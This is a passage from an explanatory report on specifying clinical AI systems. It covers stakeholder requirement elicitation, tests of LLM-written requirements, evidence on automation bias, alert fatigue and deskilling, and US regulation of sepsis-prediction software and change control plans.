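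A two-hour online workshop with the same five doctors revealed tasks that the interviews had missed, such as discussing results with colleagues and patients. It also exposed a disagreement between one doctor who wanted patients to be able to read and correct their records in the system and another who feared that some patients would add so much that consultations would become confusing. Another doctor asked to see the source behind each suggested diagnosis to judge whether it was reliable. The researchers obtained this request, which is close to an evaluative requirement, without observing anyone.

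Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed trauma doctors before their experiment. Of the 19 who answered, 17 wanted to see recommended treatments and 15 wanted the patient information behind them, but only three wanted to know how developers had built the model. Nine doctors then sketched displays and commented on mock-ups, an approach that had not worked in Norway. One likely reason for the difference is that trauma doctors rely heavily on information with names and numbers, such as blood pressure, whereas the Norwegian specialists rely on an impression of movement.

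Interviews can also reveal obstacles that a better display wouldn't remove. Ercia, Yip and colleagues (2026), in *What are the views of cancer care administrators and clinicians in England*, interviewed 18 people about a tool that predicts liver and kidney damage during chemotherapy. The tool could spare low-risk patients some blood tests, but hospital protocols require one before every round of treatment. One doctor said that staff would still expect another test even if the trend made kidney failure unlikely. The tool therefore can't save any tests until hospitals change their protocols. None of the participants had used the tool, and both interviewers worked for the company that built its web platform, which may have made participants more polite about it.

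Obaidi and colleagues note that people tend to say yes when asked whether they want an explanation, because it seems to have no downside. Observation largely avoids this problem, but it takes time, and in a hospital it needs ethical approval and the trust of staff. It may also change how people behave.

A team developing a sepsis model could combine interviews with observation. It could first ask nurses to describe the last patient whose sepsis they recognised late, then watch several shifts to see how nurses raise a concern with a doctor. Next, it could show the nurses the model's scores for patients who have already gone home and write down every question they ask. The nurses would be reacting to real patients' scores without affecting anyone's care.

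### Who decides which needs count?

None of these projects consulted patients, except for one administrator in the chemotherapy study who was also a patient. In Norway, parents may one day film their infants at home for the system, but the study doesn't report asking parents what they would want to see. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* cites a project on severe mental illness to show that patients can change what a project does. That project shifted its focus to explainable AI after patients became involved.

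RadioVal is an EU-funded project to test AI tools that use MRI scans to predict how well a breast cancer will respond to chemotherapy before surgery. *Integrating Participatory Social Innovation Into Requirements Engineering for AI Health Care Solutions* (Dantas, Cabrita and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project collected requirements from 148 people between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 103 attended workshops, 23 health professionals answered a survey, 16 patients and carers joined focus groups, and six people gave long interviews. Across all four methods, 40 participants were patients or carers and 53 were health professionals. Only four were policymakers, and one represented the organisations that pay for care.

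Two researchers turned the notes into requirements, using the principles of FUTURE-AI, a guideline for medical AI, as headings. For each requirement, they recorded the source, the reason for it, who wrote it and every later change. Workshop participants who thought the wording misrepresented what the doctors had said could trace it back and object. This seems to have mattered, because 116 of the 218 requirements initially specified changed substantially in content or priority after workshops.

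The final list had 184 requirements from three sources.

| Source | Specified | Accepted | "Must have" | "Will not have" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's grant agreement | 44 | 44 | 38 | 0 |
| Stakeholders and background research | 158 | 125 | 40 | 15 |
| Regulations | 16 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 218 | 184 | 85 | 15 |

The team kept all 44 requirements from the grant agreement but removed 33 of the 158 in the stakeholder group. It merged similar requirements, so some of the 33 may have been duplicates. It rejected the rest because they were outside the project's scope or not feasible with the available technology and money. The grant agreement had largely set that scope before the consultation began, so patients and clinicians could refine the plan more easily than change it.

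### How five experts set the priorities

Five experts from the project's clinical, technical and stakeholder engagement teams rated each requirement. "Must have" scored 2 points, "should have" 1, "could have" 0 and "will not have" −1. Requirements that averaged at least 1.5 were classed as "must have", and those that averaged 0.5 to 1.4 as "should have". All five experts agreed on 76 of the 184 requirements, or 41%.

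The five experts disagreed most about a requirement to prevent racial bias in the algorithm's predictions. Three called it a "must have". The other two chose "could have", because the training data contained little information on race. The average score is (2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 1.2, which makes it a "should have".

This average combines how much the requirement matters with how hard it is to meet. The two experts who gave the lower rating did so because the requirement would be difficult to fulfil, but that doesn't make bias less important. A team that scored importance and difficulty separately would see that the requirement was important but blocked by missing data, and could write a data requirement to fix that.

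In focus groups with Pink Ribbon, an organisation of young cancer patients in Poland, participants asked for information about further care and clinical trials that patients might be able to join. The request was rated "will not have". Dantas and colleagues call it clearly valuable, but say it would have needed substantial resources that the project lacked. Leaving it out may well have been the right decision for a research project with a fixed budget. However, no patients took part in the scoring, because the team thought the technical wording would make it hard for them. An expert who had worked on the earlier consultations was there to help preserve their views.

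Dantas and colleagues accept that this could not replace patients' own involvement. A team can also solve the problem of wording. "The tool will not tell you about clinical trials, because we cannot afford to keep the list up to date" is easy to understand, and patients could have said whether they would give up something else to get that information. They might have disagreed with one another, since the project's two patient focus groups, one of younger and one of older adults, had noticeably different concerns.

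The consultation was thorough, but there is no evidence that it produced a better tool, because the project was not compared with a similar one that had no consultation. Dantas and colleagues claim only to have shown that the process is feasible and useful in practice. Their main example of requirements that shaped a design is medigan, a software library for generating artificial medical images. Its users are AI developers, so it provides little evidence about whether the needs of patients or clinicians reached the finished product. Some entries on the list would also be hard to verify, such as a patient's wish to understand at all times which treatments are available to them. The need is real, but someone still has to decide what the system must display and when.

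### Can a language model supply the requirements?

Consulting this many people is slow, so researchers have tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could write the requirements instead. *Context-Aware LLMs for Healthcare Requirements Engineering* (Resendez, Hornback and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a European project that aims to let hospitals analyse health and genetic data while protecting patients' privacy. About 60 people had already helped produce the project's list of 366 requirements through surveys, workshops and focus groups over 18 months.

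The researchers gave the same task to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They varied the background material (none, a summary of the project proposal, or scientific literature) and the role they told the model to take (paediatrician, geneticist or none). They ran each of the 27 combinations 50 times, which produced 1,350 outputs. Software then compared the meaning of each generated requirement with every requirement on the human list and counted a match if the similarity score was at least 0.70 out of 1.

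On average, only 0.58% to 5.33% of the generated requirements resembled any on the human list, depending on the combination of model, role and background material. The best result came from Gemini in the role of a geneticist with no background material. Gemini wrote about 22 requirements at a time without such material, so this was roughly one match per attempt. Models given no literature wrote more than three times as many requirements as models given it, but providing the literature did not clearly improve the share that matched. The assigned role made little difference. Repeated runs of the same combination produced requirements with nearly identical meanings, so asking again would add little.

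Nobody judged whether the other 95% or more of the requirements were sensible, so these figures don't show that they were useless. The human list is also an incomplete record of what the system needs. When Obaidi and colleagues compared interviews with a survey of the same company's staff, only 25 of the 133 needs from interviews also appeared in the survey, so two groups of people can produce quite different lists as well. In a fairer test, clinicians would rate human and generated requirements without knowing which were which.

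The three models are no longer the newest, and stronger ones may do better, but part of the gap comes from missing information. The human list came from discussions in which people stated priorities and settled disagreements that no document recorded. Even a stronger model could not account for nurses on a particular ward writing down temperatures at the end of a shift unless someone supplied that detail.

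Models may therefore be more useful for analysing what people have said. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) tested a tool called LENS on 12 interview transcripts from cybersecurity work. LENS achieved an F1 score of 84.4% for explicitly stated requirements. F1 is high only if a tool finds most of the requirements and adds few false ones. LENS also suggested unstated requirements that seemed to follow from the work described, and experts thought 75% of these could save time or automate something useful. The test was small and outside healthcare, and a transcript would not have captured the silent replay that led to the Norwegian graph.

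A model could also conduct the interviews, but there is little evidence on how well that works. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), which presents a way to test models as interviewers, identifies only one closely related earlier study, and that study covered two scenarios.

For now, a hospital could use a model's list as a prompt in a workshop, but only after people have spoken freely. In the interviews by Obaidi and colleagues, participants named 14.8 needs on average when they saw a checklist after open questions, and 11.7 when they saw it at the start. The team should also record which suggestions came from the model, and leave each one out of the specification until a clinician or patient confirms the need.

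## How do users' reactions change what the system achieves?

Clinicians can ask for a system, like it and use it every day, yet make worse decisions with it than without it. *Acceptance* means that people use a system, while *appropriate reliance* means that they follow its output when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Acceptance is easier to measure because a questionnaire or a count of logins is enough, whereas measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

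If a hospital requires only that doctors act on a system's alerts, it can end up rewarding harmful treatment. Suppose Michigan told its doctors to give antibiotics to at least 80% of the 51 or so patients the sepsis alert would flag each day. Only about seven of them would have sepsis, so to meet the target, doctors would have to treat at least 34 people a day who did not have it.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) measured reliance directly in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then read a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six dangerously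 wrong. When asked what they would do if the recommended dose were about to be given automatically, the doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

Overall, the doctors accepted 53% of the recommendations. A doctor who judged every case correctly would have accepted 67%. One who never looked at the patient could have accepted 100%, and would therefore rank highest if doctors were measured by acceptance rate.

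Doctors on a real ward would probably stop fewer than 83% of unsafe doses. The doses in the experiment were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the doctors had chosen their own dose before they saw the recommendation. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, because it also counts doctors who asked for a second opinion.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

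| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these images right. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work, because real products make far fewer errors and no patient depended on the answers.

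Training does not reliably stop doctors from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

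A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI. The study was small, and its test set deliberately contained many errors.

If nurses reacted to a sepsis alert in the same way, the alert could do more harm than good. Suppose nurses working alone notice 71 of every 100 patients with sepsis. An alert that flags 60 of the 100 would raise the total to about 88 if nurses followed up every flagged patient and stayed as vigilant about the other 40. If they noticed only 39% of the unflagged patients, the total would be 76, and most of the benefit would be lost. If the alert flagged only 42, Michigan's figure when patients without a valid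 score count as missed, the same 39% would bring the total to 65, fewer than the nurses noticed alone. The percentages come from mammography and may not apply to sepsis, but a hospital can measure its own.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. In the sepsis simulation, the nurse tried to persuade each doctor to accept one of the unsafe doses, and two junior doctors gave in.

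### Rejecting correct advice

The opposite failure, rejecting good advice, is often called algorithm aversion and is harder to measure. The sepsis doctors stopped 29% of safe recommendations, but their own doses may have been just as safe, because experts do not agree on the best dose.

Doctors using an AI system can perform worse than the system does alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and others may have asked the model poor questions and never received the right answer, but the trial did not measure which happened. *RareLens* (2026) reports a similar gap for a system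 that helps with rare diseases. Doctors successfully completed 0.8% of cases from start to finish on their own and 10.0% with the system, which was less than half the 21.3% that the system completed alone.

A requirement that encourages doctors to overrule the system can therefore also do harm. At the rates in the sepsis simulation, if 10 of every 100 recommendations were wrong, doctors would stop about eight of the 10 wrong ones and 26 of the 90 correct ones. They would stop more wrong recommendations than correct ones only if the system was wrong more than about 26% of the time. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Stopping a dangerous dose could save a life, and stopping a safe one may do no harm if the doctor's own dose is also safe.

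### Too many alerts

*Alert fatigue* means that staff respond less carefully, or not at all, as alerts accumulate. The experiments above could not show it, because no doctor saw more than 60 cases. The evidence for it is mainly indirect. According to Sánchez, about 88% of alerts were false in a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. Ignoring the alerts would therefore have seemed sensible to a nurse, even though some of the flagged patients had sepsis.

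Users' reactions can also depend on the form of the alert. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that some doctors found the sound of a polyp detector especially disturbing but did not react the same way to the box it drew on the screen.

Alert fatigue can make a less sensitive setting safer. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, staff who followed up half of the 135 alerts reached about 20 patients with sepsis. The higher threshold produces 68 alerts and flags only 30 patients with sepsis instead of 40, but if staff followed up 80% of those alerts, they would reach about 24. The higher threshold reaches more patients with sepsis whenever it increases the follow-up rate by more than a third. A hospital cannot calculate follow-up rates from the model's error rates, so it has to measure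 how staff respond at each setting.

### Does skill fade?

If a system does part of a doctor's work for long enough, the doctor may get worse at doing it alone. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI detector. The study counted only colonoscopies done without the detector. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months afterwards. The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, reports that detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts.

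Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the fall. A Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a detector. It counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
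| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the detector. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the detector was removed than before it was introduced. However, the trial cannot rule out a loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result.

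The two studies also measured doctors' unaided work at different points. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would not help much if a hospital used its system every day and suddenly lost it in a power cut, because its staff would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

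### When do clinician and system beat either alone?

Clinicians usually do better with AI than without it, but often worse than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which combines experiments from many fields, found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, across 1,955 comparisons. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 52 clinical studies.

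The benefit of combining a person with an AI depends heavily on which of them performs better alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which the combination outperformed both when the humans were better than the AI, plausibly because people who know more than the system can tell when it is wrong. The users with the most to gain from AI may therefore also be the most at risk of being misled by it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that AI improved the most junior readers most in a Taiwanese study. In the mammography experiment, however, the inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled.

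The task also matters. The best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common, so the AI-supported method did not find more cancers by missing others. The trial did not test the AI alone or measure deaths.

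Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a suggested diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. This explanation fits the results of MASAI and the GPT-4 trial, but nobody has tested it directly.

How people work with the AI may also make a difference. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians used a version of GPT customised for collaboration, which combined their assessment with its own and commented on both. They scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources when the AI gave its opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when it went second. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which did not study clinicians, found that people improved by 16 to 24 points when they worked with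 AI, even on questions the AI could not answer alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong.

A sepsis alert is closer to one-way advice than to a conversation, so a hospital should not assume that staff will correct the alert's mistakes just because people can do so in a conversation.

### Do explanations help people spot errors?

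A common remedy is to have the system explain its output so that clinicians can see when it is wrong. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this. Clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, and 226 of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions while 231 did not, according to The Hospitalist. Accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the clinicians' baseline when a normal model came with explanations. It fell 11.3 points when the model was deliberately biased, and explanations did not prevent the fall.

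Eye-tracking in the sepsis simulation suggests one reason. Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, but they did not give more attention to the explanations on it or look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often. This result comes from only 19 doctors, because the eye-tracking equipment did not work for the other half.

Several trials have compared AI with and without explanations on ordinary cases, with mixed results:

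- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI raised accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Explanations increased doctors' trust and confidence but not their accuracy.
- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% with explanations, a further gain that could be due to chance.
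- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, which was statistically significant.

The first of these results shows why it is risky to measure only trust. Doctors who become more confident without becoming more accurate will be harder to correct.

The type of explanation an AI gives may matter more than whether it gives one. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than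 those who saw the bare diagnosis. The list produced no significant gain. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% when a wrong diagnosis came with step-by-step reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis repeated wrong diagnoses in 25% to 31% of cases, so reasoning had no clear advantage over a bare diagnosis for spotting errors. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases instead of 75%), which could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the model's accuracy, but was not significant when they compared only cases that GPT-4 got right in every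 format or wrong in every format.

The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so a team that chose between them by asking users would have had no reason to reject the list. The same caution applies to the Norwegian cerebral palsy graph. Clinicians liked it, but nobody tested how it affected accuracy.

### Requirements for people and system together

A hospital can turn these findings into requirements on the whole system. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends measuring the accuracy of clinicians and AI together, the time they take to decide, and the effect on their work. For a sepsis alert, the hospital might write the following requirements, though it would have to set its own minimums.

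| | Requirement | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Joint performance | Nurses with the alert shall recognise more patients with sepsis than nurses without it, and no fewer of those the system misses | Randomly assign nurses to assess past cases with or without the alert |
| Time to respond | A clinician shall examine 90% of flagged patients within 30 minutes | Run practice alerts by day, at night and at weekends |
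| Alert limit | The system shall raise at most ten alerts per 12-hour shift on a 20-bed ward | Count alerts in a silent evaluation, then simulate the busiest shift and check whether responses slow down |
| Overrides | Staff shall be able to dismiss an alert and record why within 15 seconds | Time staff, and check that a reviewer can understand the reasons |
| Training | Before using the alert, each nurse shall respond correctly to at least 16 of 20 practice cases that the system gets wrong | Try the cases on a sample of nurses, and check that those who pass also do well on new cases |
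| Practice without the system | Each ward shall screen patients by hand for one shift a month | Measure unaided recognition during the silent evaluation, then run a drill with the alert off |

The test of joint performance needs to include many cases that the system gets wrong in order to measure automation bias. The hospital then has to adjust the result to the system's real error rate. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions for the later images were wrong, and the inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% of all the later images correctly. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had reacted the same way, they would have graded about 77% correctly. But their reactions might change, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

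Testers also have to separate the errors that the system causes from those that clinicians would make anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a good way to do this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see it only in some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases when they could see the suggestion and 38.8% when they could not. Without the second figure, the assistant would seem responsible for all of these errors. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, so a hospital would need a larger test.

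The assistant also increased the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three, from 62.3% to 74.6%, and made consultations 10.7% longer. Doctors rated it highly for usefulness and satisfaction. One of the three researchers works for the assistant's manufacturer.

A time limit is worth including because faster action can be the main benefit. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres where software detected blocked arteries and alerted the team by group message, which reduced the time to treatment by about 11 minutes. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

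Recorded reasons can show why staff disagree with the system. A nurse specialist told Ercia and colleagues that a unit adopting their chemotherapy tool would need a clear process for recording each recommendation and the next steps. But if staff have to type a reason only when they overrule the system, agreeing becomes quicker. Sánchez cites advice that doctors should record their justification either way. For an alert that fires many times a shift, letting staff choose a reason with one tap, whether they accept or overrule it, might be a reasonable compromise.

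The training requirement specifies a result because the trial in Pakistan showed that 20 hours of teaching does not guarantee one. The number of practice cases matters because a nurse who spots only 60% of the system's errors has about a one in three chance of getting at least four out of five right, but only a one in twenty chance of getting at least 16 out of 20. The hospital should include cases that the system gets right, or nurses could pass by rejecting everything. It should also ensure that inexperienced staff can reach a senior colleague. In the sepsis simulation, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, and the juniors stopped or referred about as many unsafe doses as the seniors.

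No test before release can show whether staff will lose skills over the following year. The hospital can only measure beforehand how well they work without the system, then compare that with later results. It would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland. A department could collect that many, but an individual doctor would take far too long, so this audit cannot replace regular practice.

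## What does the law require developers to write down?

A hospital can choose most of the requirements for its sepsis alert, but the law imposes others. These depend mainly on the *intended use*, which is the manufacturer's account of what the product is for, who will use it and on which patients. The intended use determines whether software is a medical device and, if it is, largely determines its risk class and therefore how much evidence the manufacturer needs before selling it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation calls this the "intended purpose" and counts sales material as well as the label and instructions, so a claim in an advertisement counts even if the manual is more cautious.

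### How one phrase can make software a device

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from device law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria a product must meet to be exempt. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. And the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation.

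Small changes in wording can decide whether FDA enforces its device rules. In one of FDA's examples, it does not intend to enforce them for a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It would oversee the same tool if the tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours. FDA reasons that people who must act urgently have little time to check a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias.

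FDA explicitly lists software as a device if it detects sepsis and alerts a professional. Adding a graph that lets nurses compare the software's score with their own assessment would not exempt the software, because the decision would still be urgent.

Poor documentation can also make software count as a device. In another example, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, but FDA still considers the tool a device because doctors cannot tell which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent or what drove each suggestion. Manufacturers that want to stay outside device law therefore have a reason to disclose these facts. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how FDA interprets the law.

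### What sepsis software needs in the United States

The US sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. When FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore in 2024, it assigned class II to software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis and set binding conditions for all such products.

| | What the manufacturer must provide | What FDA leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Tests on representative patients under realistic conditions, and a list of situations in which the software may perform worse | How broad the intended use is |
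| Data | Separate training and test data, an account of how experts decided who had sepsis, and an analysis of missing inputs | The definition of sepsis and the sample size |
| Performance | Objective measures, results by site and patient group, and a monitoring plan | Which measures to use, the pass mark and the result that triggers action |
| People | Evidence that the intended users can operate the software safely and interpret its output | How to test this and how many errors are acceptable |

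Performance goals must be "clinically justified", but the conditions set no minimum for them. The monitoring plan must include a way to tell users how well the software currently performs.

The ImmunoScore's intended use covers patients whose clinicians already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Its test results are therefore weak evidence of how well an alert would perform if it is meant to screen every adult in the hospital before anyone orders a culture.

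A device's class can change as regulators learn more about it. In March, FDA (2026) moved two types of device for detecting skin cancer from class III to class II. The new category's name limits use to "physicians trained in the diagnosis and management of skin cancer", so the intended user is part of the legal definition.

International standards add more general duties. ISO 13485 covers a manufacturer's quality system, and FDA regulations have incorporated it since February 2026. IEC 62304 requires documented software requirements and tests that trace back to them. IEC 62366-1 covers usability. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level.

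These rules are a better fit for companies that sell products than for hospitals that build their own models. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that regulators should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

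### What changed in 2026

| US document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidance on decision-support software | Final, revised on 6 January and corrected on 29 January |
| Guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software | Withdrawn on 7 January |
| Guidance on change control plans for AI devices | Final since August 2025 |
| Guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life | Draft since January 2025 |
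| Rule on disclosing facts about predictive tools in health records | Repealed, with effect from the turn of the year |

Lawyers disagree about how much the January changes matter. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the new decision-support guidance incremental, whereas Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift in FDA's approach. For a sepsis alert, Cooley's description is more accurate, because FDA's 2022 guidance also treated such alerts as devices. The change matters more for less urgent tools that give a single recommendation. FDA now says it will not enforce device rules for these tools if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the other criteria.

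FDA withdrew the clinical evaluation document, but the decision-support guidance it reissued three weeks later still lists the document among the agency's existing policies, with a link to the international forum that wrote it.

FDA's draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is the closest thing to a general US specification for medical AI. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises what developers should provide under the draft, including a device description, performance validation, a risk management plan and labelling that explains the AI's limitations. FDA aims to finish the guidance by the autumn of 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Until then, developers can use the draft as a checklist, but the final version may differ.

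### The end of the federal model card

The repealed disclosure rule applied to electronic health record software certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These facts covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. The rule applied to tools such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores.

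ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule issued in October and known as HTI-5, abolishes these "model cards". Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but removed 14.

ONC's reason was that the cards had no demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. There is little evidence that disclosure makes care safer, but the duty lasted less than two years. Its most likely benefit was to help hospitals choose and test products, which measures of clinical care might not detect. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels, which seems fair because such labels help people compare products even though they do not limit what a product contains.

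The repeal matters most for tools that are not devices. FDA's labelling conditions for sepsis software still require much of the same information, but only from manufacturers that go through FDA review. A hospital should therefore ask suppliers for proof of authorisation and, for any tool that does not need authorisation, include the old model card's questions in the contract.

### A change control plan for one update

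A manufacturer normally has to apply to FDA again before it makes a significant change to a device. A *predetermined change control plan* lets it describe certain changes in its original application and make them later without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on these plans for AI devices. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

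Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain its sepsis alert every year on recent records. Its plan allows changes to the fitted model and the alert threshold, but the patient population, users, inputs and outcome definition must stay the same. A version for children would therefore need a new application.

For each update, the manufacturer sets aside eight weeks of encounters from a hospital as busy as Michigan, which would include about 600 sepsis cases. It uses none of them for retraining. It runs the old and new models on the same encounters and counts patients without a valid score as missed. Any of these results stops the release:

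- The 95% confidence interval for the change in overall sensitivity includes a fall of more than two percentage points.
- PPV is below 10%.
- Measured sensitivity falls by more than five points in any patient group named in the plan.

| | Sepsis cases | Old model flags | New model flags | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 600 | 330 (55%) | 354 (59%) | +4 points |
| Under 34 | 80 | 36 (45%) | 28 (35%) | −10 points |
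| 34 and over | 520 | 294 (57%) | 326 (63%) | +6 points |

Overall, the new model catches 60 cases that the old one missed and misses 36 that the old one caught. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 1 to 7 points, so the update passes the first test. Suppose PPV is 15%, which passes the second test. The update still fails because of the younger patients, so the manufacturer has to keep the old model in use and record the failure.

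The developer cannot make the failed update acceptable by lowering the threshold for younger patients unless the plan already allows separate thresholds. Even then, the developer would need new test data, because it would have chosen the threshold after seeing these results.

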